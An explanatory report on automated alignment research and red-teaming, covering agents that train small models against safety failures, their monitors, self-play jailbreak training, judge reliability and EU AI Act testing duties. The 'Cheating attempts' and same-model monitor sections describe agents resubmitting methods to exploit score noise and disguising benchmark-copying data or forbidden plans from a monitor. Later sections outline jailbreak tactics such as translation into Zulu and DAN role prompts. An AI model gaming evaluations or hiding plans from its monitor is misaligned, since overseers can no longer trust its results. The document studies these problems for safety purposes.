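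Another monitor compares the code with the paper. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different, or if the paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covers only the exact code that the monitor read, and the evaluator does not score a method without it, so an agent that changes its code needs a new approval. This prevents an agent from showing the monitor a harmless program and then running a different one.

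Finally, each failure has a held-out benchmark, stored under a separate user account that only the evaluator can open. To read the test cases, an agent would have to get past the operating system's file permissions. This is a stronger safeguard than in *A3*, where the agents wrote the held-out queries themselves.

### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. The table gives the results from the August version of the study and the number of methods the agents proposed for each failure.

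| Failure | Model trained | Gap closed | Methods | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 44 | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 163 | New dataset with other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 151 | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 152 | New kind of jailbreak and different grader |
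| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 170 | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 209 | EU privacy cases from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 162 | Unseen games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 200 | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 188 | Science questions |
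| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 221 | New dataset with repeated pushback |

On the held-out benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Because the researchers also used these benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, they ran another test that had played no part in the choice. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not carry over to new tests, which supports using several.

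The winning scores are still too high. Chen and colleagues point out that each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. For example, if 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap and chance typically moved each measured score by 5 percentage points, the best would score about 63%. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and the scores rose steadily during each run. Even so, the method that scored 82% for deception would probably score lower on fresh test cases.

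After the training, scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten winning methods. These results, in the researchers' own appendix, contradict Anthropic's statement that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". For five of the methods, including those against prompt injection and jailbreaks, the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points. These methods passed because the capability check rejects a method only when the evidence of harm is statistically clear, which requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points with 200 test prompts. Any one of the drops could be chance, but if scores were as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, since they share the same prompts and some share a model, but chance is still a poor explanation. The current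 paper says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability; the August abstract did not include the word "largely".

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each could work for up to eight hours at $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. Chen and colleagues then implemented the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures for which people proposed methods, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

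The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't see their score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some of the ideas might have needed only a small adjustment. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to outscore the human ideas.

For deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people. The 85% is an average of winning methods, each the best of a long run, while the 20% is an average of single attempts by six people. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, according to the same post. Both methods had the same main idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods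 and people refine them. They decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

People may not need to supply the first idea, however. The researchers started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The results were similar. In the April study, giving each agent a different starting direction had helped considerably. The August agents could all draw on the literature survey, which may have made further suggestions less valuable.

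### Cheating attempts

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious transcript in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%).

In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix. It was a resubmission of a method that already worked well, and the researchers did not report it as a winner.

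Resubmission is the least sinister kind of cheating here, but it exploits the same weakness as the April agents' choice of lucky seeds. An agent that can get many noisy scores and keep the best has a reason to keep trying. The evaluator could remove much of that incentive by retesting the leading methods on new cases and ranking them only on the retest.

The 2.4% is also a minimum, since it counts only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. To estimate how much the monitor missed, people would have to read a large random sample of the other 1,562 transcripts. If they read only 100 and found no cheating, the rate among the 1,562 could still be about 3%, which would be more cases than the monitor caught.

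### The test on an early version of Opus 4.8

The small models in the main study are far weaker than the agents that trained them. If developers want AI to help align its successors, the weaker model will have to train the stronger one. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the checkpoint, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

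Sonnet 5 had less freedom than the agents in the main study. It could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full production training, closed 72%.

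This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the results on small models, where Petri was the independent test. In this case, Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search, and the 65% is the best of those scores. Anthropic also calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures, so the figure doesn't compare equivalent tasks. The researchers caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using the method in a released model.

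### Who checks the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate, in contrast to the problems discussed in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work, because reviewers may miss mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. In the August version of their own paper, Chen and colleagues replied that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The current version instead contrasts "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with open-ended human judgment.

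The newer wording is more accurate. A benchmark prevents a reviewer from being swayed by a persuasive but wrong paper, which is useful when agents produce hundreds of them. But people still chose the benchmark and decided that it measured the right thing. If they were wrong, the agents would spend 48 hours getting better at the wrong thing, and their higher scores would be mistaken for progress.

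The researchers checked each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 test cases and 25 model responses. This is sensible, but the benchmarks average around 200 cases. If 10 of 200 cases were mislabeled, a random sample of 25 would miss all ten about a quarter of the time. Some benchmarks also use a model as judge. In the Petri tests of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and graded them. People found errors in the automatic judges for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and similar errors could affect these scores, although Sonnet 4.6 is newer than those judges.

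Using several benchmarks helps less if they measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three underlying factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between models. The paper also warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test. In the August study, the agents' three deception benchmarks were all parts of a single benchmark, MASK. The held-out tests for privacy and power seeking also came from benchmarks that the agents were already working on. These tests can catch a method that fits particular test cases too closely, but they are less likely to reveal a flaw in the benchmark itself.

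A model can raise a sound metric and still miss the point of its task. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, describes three case studies in which models often misunderstood the spirit of an alignment problem when they had a number to raise. Each run also produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. Anthropic's short method papers should make the work easier to follow, but a person still has to find the few that matter among 1,600.

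Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues list this as a way automated alignment could fail, since the agents would have no score to improve. A developer might then report falling rates for ten failures while an eleventh, which nobody had measured, remained in the model.

### When the monitor is the same model as the researcher

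Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. A practical reason for using the same model for all three tasks is that a monitor has to understand complicated training code, and a much weaker model might miss a trick that Opus 4.8 could invent.

The two copies may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues observe that errors in automated research are likely to be correlated because the agents share weights, training and data. Suppose the researcher and monitor each overlook a certain kind of leaked benchmark data 10% of the time. Both would overlook it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they always missed the same cases, and then the second check would add nothing.

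A copy may also find it easier to predict what the monitor will accept. One agent planned to put wrong beliefs into its training prompts, as a sycophancy benchmark does, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The later search caught this. A plan that the agent sincerely considered generic would be harder to catch, because the monitor would probably agree and the reasoning would show no deceit.

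Some safeguards don't depend on Opus 4.8's judgement, such as the file permissions on the held-out data and the rule that approval covers only one version of the code. For those that do, Anthropic could add a monitor from another developer and have people review a random sample of approvals. Models from different developers share some training data and methods, so their errors wouldn't be fully independent, but they are less likely to coincide than those of two copies of the same model. These checks would also help with accountability. At present, the record can show that a method was approved, but a model gave that approval by applying rules the researchers wrote, and the researchers have to answer for how well it applied them.

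### Whether models can judge safety research

If models could judge the value of safety research as well as experts, people might eventually let them choose the benchmarks too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this ability in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other experts are an estimated 77% accurate on these pairs.

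The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Opus 4.8, which Anthropic used as both researcher and monitor. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at carrying out tasks evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of safety proposals.

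Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. A monitor with a similar bias might favour a method paper because it closely echoes the rules.

The test also has limits. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Before the filtering, the experts' agreement was only 53%. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule lends this some support, because researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals in the first round, or six minutes each. The labels may partly reflect first impressions, so a model that disagrees with them may not be wrong.

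Choosing between proposals is also a different task from checking whether code contains forbidden data, so Opus 4.8 could be poor at the first and good at the second. Finding a training method is a third task, and the agents in the August study did it well once people had set the benchmarks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes the same division of labour, in which AI takes on safety tasks with an easily checked numerical result and people decide which numbers are worth improving.

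## Repeating the results of a self-play training run

Only OpenAI can run GPT-Red, but anyone with four large GPUs can train Self-RedTeam, a smaller self-play system. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which first appeared in June 2025 and comes mostly from the University of Washington. Another team has since tested one of the Self-RedTeam models and trained a new one from the paper's code. Most of the safety gains held up, but one did not, and the new model was much less useful than the original.

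### How Self-RedTeam works

A single model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a seed prompt, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it to get past the defender's safeguards. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. In each role the model reasons before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text. Half of the seeds are harmless requests that the attacker has to make look suspicious, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

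The judge is WildGuard, a guard model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or harmful. It decides whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns a reward for a harmless reply and an equal penalty for a harmful one. It earns a further reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and a penalty for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the opposite of each of these rewards and penalties. It also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent, which discourages it from turning a harmless seed into a harmful request.

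Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender would answer every possible prompt safely. But "safely" here means safely according to the judge, and the researchers point out that they haven't shown that training ever reaches the equilibrium.

They trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A run takes two to four hours. For the largest model, the attack success rate (here the share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply) fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. On HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, it fell from 13.1% to 6.4%. HarmBench is the more independent test, because WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training.

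To find out how much the changing attacker contributed, the researchers trained other defenders on a fixed set of prompts. The largest of these scored 50.5% on WildJailbreak and 8.4% on HarmBench, so self-play did better on both. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play also did better on WildJailbreak (48.9% against 56.6%) but made almost no difference on HarmBench (16.1% against 15.9%). The evidence that this training makes models safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that self-play is the reason.

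Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had merely learned to score well with WildGuard. They trained the same Qwen model with a newer guard model, Qwen3Guard, as judge and kept the original tests. Compared with the WildGuard-trained version, eight of eleven scores improved and one stayed the same. The other two, which measured how often the model answered harmless requests, fell by about one percentage point or less. This is good evidence against that explanation, although two guard models can make the same mistakes.

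### Replay, rerun and replication

The code is public, and its repository page, *Self-RedTeam* by mickelliu, links to trained checkpoints and to WildGuard. The training prompts come from public datasets. The paper describes gated access to the weights, with conditions users must accept first, because someone could misuse the attacker role. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user xudongwu has published a separate reproduction, *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, labelled with the exact code version and training step.

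One option for outsiders is a replay, which scores a training run's saved outputs again. This requires the prompts, the replies, and the judge's exact version and settings. A replay can expose a counting error or show how much a result depends on the judge, but it can't show whether the training would work a second time.

A rerun repeats the training itself, which takes the code, the data, the starting weights, the judge and enough computing power. If several reruns agree, the recipe is reliable, but the reruns will also repeat any flaw in the judge.

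A replication tests the same claim with a different attacker or judge. It requires only access to the trained model, and a successful one is the best evidence that the model is safer beyond the developer's own test. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong or the new test may be measuring something else. Outsiders can attempt a replication for GPT-5.6, but they don't have the saved attacks needed for a replay or the attacker needed for a rerun.

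### What happened when others tested Self-RedTeam

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present AdvGame, a rival method from Meta that trains separate attacker and defender models. They compared it with Self-RedTeam. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used the released Self-RedTeam checkpoint and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the replies, which makes this a replication.

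| Test | Success rate before and after training, Liu and colleagues | Before and after, Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

On the first three tests, both teams found that training cut the attack success rate by 41% to 47%, although they measured different rates. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, the improvement disappeared in the replication. The judge may be responsible, or the released checkpoint may be unusually weak on this test, since Liu and colleagues report an average of three runs. The improvement also shrank against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after seeing each reply. Liu and colleagues measured a drop from 30.5% to 18.5%, while Paulus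 and colleagues measured a drop from 45.0% to 37.2%.

For Llama 3.1, the Meta team reran the training with the public code and a new judge. Safety improved greatly, with attack success on WildJailbreak falling from 58.6% to 11.5%. But the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 72.8%, compared with a fall to only 93.6% in the original work. The score for general chat quality fell from 29.9 to 13.1, whereas Liu and colleagues had seen a drop from 24.7 to 21.4.

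One possible cause of the difference is an optional part of the recipe, in which the model also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities. When Liu and colleagues left this out, their Llama model answered 85.2% of the harmless prompts and scored 17.7 for chat. Paulus and colleagues don't specify whether they used it. They also had little reason to tune a competitor's method, though they thank Mickel Liu, the first author of that method's paper, for comments. They could repeat the training because the code was public, but the code alone wasn't enough to establish why the result differed.

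### Why two training runs differ

Much of the variation in results comes from chance. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method that updates an attacker and a defender in turn. The researchers trained each version with three random seeds. With the full recipe, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When the attacker had no practice before the joint training, the average was 32.1% and the standard deviation was 16.9 points. If the results follow a bell curve, a researcher who ran each version once would see the worse recipe do better about 28% of the time.

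Fixing the random seed doesn't necessarily make a self-play run repeatable. Liu and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Llama model that shared the seed for drawing prompts. The attacker role began refusing to write attacks after about 200 steps in one and never refused in the other, and the two defenders scored 26.2% and 33.2% on WildJailbreak. The seed fixed only the choice of prompts, and the model's words were still sampled at random. A small early difference can grow in self-play because each role trains on what the other has just done.

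Testing also adds noise. Liu and colleagues report that self-play raised the chat score of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.4 to 34.9, but another table in the same paper gives the model's score before self-play as 35.0. The two scores for the same model before self-play differ by 1.6 points, which is more than the reported improvement of 1.5 points.

A self-play run is harder to repeat faithfully because the attacker adapts to the defender during training. Saving the attacks from one run and training a new defender on them isn't enough, because those attacks wouldn't adapt to the new defender's weaknesses. Paulus and colleagues tested something similar by training AdvGame with an attacker that learned the required format but didn't improve. The defender's HarmBench score hardly changed (5.1% against 4.7%), but attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time instead of 8.5%.

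The two teams disagree about the stability of GRPO, a popular training method that rewards each output according to how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. Paulus and colleagues found that rewards swung widely during training and that the resulting defender was weaker, with 14.9% on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO and had no unstable runs, even when they removed parts of their recipe one at a time. Among other differences, they normalised each kind of reward separately, so the instability probably came from the earlier set-up and not from GRPO itself. Paulus and colleagues had acknowledged that better tuning might fix it. Stable training doesn't guarantee consistent results, however, since the Microsoft runs with the widest spread in safety scores also looked stable during training.

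#### Attackers that narrow to a few methods

A run can also go wrong when the attacker keeps repeating tactics that work, as earlier attackers did. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request inside a detailed story, 86.3% of the time. The self-play attacker used its most common tactic only 29.8% of the time, a clear improvement, but five tactics still made up about 99% of its attacks.

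*Active Attacks* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the attacker's having little incentive to explore once it has found prompts that earn a high reward. The paper proposes periodically retraining the defender on the attacks collected so far, so that the easy ones stop working. This raised the cross-attack success rate (apparently the success rate of one method's attacks against a model hardened with another's) from 0.07% to 31.28%, with 6% more computation.

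AdvGRPO's attackers collapsed onto a narrow set of framings even though the defender kept learning, so a changing defender is not always enough to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that keep a model's word choices varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. If the attackers in two reruns settle on different tactics, their defenders could have the same success rate but different weaknesses.

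#### Models that outsiders can't keep

Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training and as the target on which their attackers first practised. GPT-4.1 runs on OpenAI's servers, so if OpenAI changes or retires it, nobody can repeat the training exactly. The GPT-4o verdicts on Self-RedTeam have the same weakness. Anyone can download and keep WildGuard, so it avoids this problem. When a hosted judge disappears, researchers who saved the model's replies can at least have a new judge score them.

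### Whether success rates from different studies can be compared

A table in the AdvGRPO paper makes Self-RedTeam look less effective than it was because it mixes results from different judges. It lists HarmBench attack success rates of 18.8% for the untrained Qwen model and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the 18.8% themselves with HarmBench's own classifier, but copied the 16.8% from the AdvGame paper, which used GPT-4o as the judge. In that paper the untrained model scored 31.6%, so Self-RedTeam had almost halved the rate under a single judge. This mismatch also affects Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench, at 4.7% each.

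The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored them in three ways. One attack translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It had the highest success rate of the eight (96.0%) when scored by a program that looked for refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7%) when scored by a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Often the target model had not refused but had only translated the request back into English.

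Few researchers would now defend a search for refusal phrases as the only judge, but the two more sophisticated judges also disagreed with each other. For an attack that hides requests in science fiction, a trained classifier found no successes, while the language model put the success rate at 37.3%. The study covers only 50 requests, and nobody validated the language model's verdicts, so it can't establish which judge was right, but it does show that changing the judge can reverse a ranking.

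The number of attempts matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the second is based on one reply per request. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Using the same judge for both isn't enough. In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. Because it makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

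Success rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking models or methods. Changes measured within one study are more likely to replicate, as the first three rows of the Self-RedTeam table suggest, but the DAN row shows the risk of relying on them without a replication. Developers can also run the final test with a judge that wasn't used in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained an attacker on a language model's verdicts, then tested it on new goals with separate detectors from garak, an open-source security tool.

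### The arithmetic of rare successes

Low success rates are especially sensitive to errors by the judge. Suppose that 1% of attacks truly succeed, and that the judge catches 80% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The expected rate is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0278

or about 2.8%, nearly three times the true figure. Roughly 71% of the reported successes are false alarms. If training then stopped every attack, the judge would still report 2%, and a complete success would look like a modest improvement.

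Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is 80% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 2%. The FPR is hard to measure precisely enough. If people re-read 500 failed attacks and find that the judge flagged 10 of them, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. With a measured attack success rate of 2.8%, the true success rate could be between zero and about 2.3%.

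False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If each goal gets 50 attempts and the judge's mistakes are independent, it will count 39.5% of the goals as successful even when no attack works. Real mistakes may cluster on certain kinds of reply, which would affect fewer goals.

Some uncertainty remains even with a perfect judge. Suppose a developer makes 2,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^2000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0015. The upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 0.15%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If an attacker produced the 2,000 prompts by varying 20 basic attacks, and the variants of each attack always succeed or fail together, the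 developer has only 20 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests once, without any attack, and no judge found a harmful answer. When they gave it each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at about 42%.

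Even a very low rate per attempt becomes important when attempts are cheap. At 0.05%, the rate OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If the 0.05% is an average over different scenarios, the result can be much lower. Suppose that 5% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 1% chance per attempt, and the rest are immune. The average is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario will succeed only about 5% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure, as GPT-Red does, may do considerably better than 39%, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones.

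Attempts against different users may not be independent either. Suppose a criminal sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people who use the same AI agent. If the agent responds almost identically each time, there may be a 1-in-2,000 chance that all the emails work, and otherwise none do. The expected number of successes is 0.5, the same as if each email independently had a 1-in-2,000 chance of working. But if the attack worked, a company that had planned for one or two hijacked accounts would have to deal with a thousand at once.

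## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

OpenAI published its 0.05% success rate for direct injections without saying how many attempts it was based on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of very capable models to keep a much fuller account of their tests. Most of these developers have also promised to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Neither the Act nor its accompanying code of practice has a rule specifically for closed loops. A closed loop can meet some of their requirements by itself, but others need people or outside organisations.

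### Article 55 and Annex XI

The Act became law in 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also assess and reduce those risks more generally, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats.

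Annex XI lists the technical documentation that developers must keep, including their evaluation methods and results, the criteria and metrics they used, and how they looked for limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe in detail any internal or external adversarial testing and any changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. A safety training loop involves both, so its developer has to describe the attacks and the retraining.

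Article 55 specifies the purpose of the testing but not who or what writes the attacks, so its wording allows an attacker model to write them. The testing must still serve that purpose, so a loop that makes a shopping agent harder to trick wouldn't count towards this duty if it revealed nothing about systemic risk, even if it was useful in other ways.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, so OpenAI had to comply from the start. Self-RedTeam's small models are far too weak to fall under Article 55.

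The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU passed in 2026, seems not to have changed these duties. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission describes two changes, neither of which concerns adversarial testing. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, and it banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. The Commission's power to enforce Article 55 began on schedule on August 2, 2026.

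### The code and its signatories

Article 55 is short, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that carry systemic risk. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing is voluntary and that companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code. This gives them more legal certainty than other methods would, but under the chapter, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

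In August 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, whose researchers developed *MART* and AdvGame, was not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

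Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for others. Prompt injection is not among the four. If an injected prompt makes an agent send one person's resignation letter, it harms that person, but systemic risk under the Act involves harm on a larger scale. An email that hijacks a thousand agents at once comes closer, particularly if the agents control important systems. The developer initially decides which risks count as systemic, so it has some influence over how much of a loop like GPT-Red falls under the strictest testing rules.

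Jailbreaks are more clearly regulated than prompt injection, because a jailbroken model might help someone build a weapon. Measure 5.1 of the code requires safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so OpenAI's best-developed loop covers the less clearly regulated problem.

Loss of control is the relevant risk for Anthropic's automated researchers, and the code lists models that autonomously create or improve other models as one possible source of it. If Anthropic used them on a model it planned to release, it would have to treat them as a potential source of risk as well as a way to reduce it.

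### Lighter checks and the full assessment

Under Measure 1.2, signatories keep assessing a model throughout its life, including during development. They can do much of this with lighter-touch evaluations, and the code gives automated evaluations as an example. Signatories decide when to run them, for instance after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. They have to justify these trigger points in the Safety and Security Framework they give to the AI Office.

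A closed loop suits this purpose. After each round of training, a program could run held-out tests on the new checkpoint and alert staff if the attack success rate had risen. Models could handle the remaining work once people had chosen the trigger points and the tests.

Before release, however, the developer must do a full assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The evaluations must meet the stricter standards in Appendix 3. The developer may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but results from a loop count only if they meet those standards.

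#### Whether automated attacks are good enough

Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Red teaming is one of several methods it suggests. This standard may favour automation, because GPT-Red was far more successful than human attackers against GPT-5.1. A company that relied only on people might therefore struggle to call its prompt injection tests state of the art. The code also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

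The same measure requires open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A closed loop is less certain to meet this requirement. GPT-Red invented its own tactics, but each environment came with a goal, and the graders rewarded only that goal. If a defender ignored the planted instructions and finished the slides, but also copied the market reports to a public folder, the attacker would lose, the defender would earn its reward, and the loop might record nothing unusual.

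Petri, the tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another, is closer to open-ended testing, although someone still has to specify what its judge looks for. The code doesn't require people to do open-ended testing, but signatories have agreed to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer that relied on models alone would therefore need good evidence that they could find problems that nobody had specified. Having people read a sample of the conversations would satisfy the requirement much more easily.

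### The standards in Appendix 3

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be rigorous in three respects. One is internal validity, which means that the results are accurate within the test setting. The code suggests demonstrating this with measures such as large enough samples, statistical tests, repeated runs under varied conditions, close inspection of outputs, and keeping test data out of training. Programs can do most of this, but close inspection is the weak point of a closed loop because the judge may miss the same errors every time. For example, repeating a test with the judge from *A Coin Flip for Safety* would not have revealed that people disagreed with most of its "harmful" verdicts.

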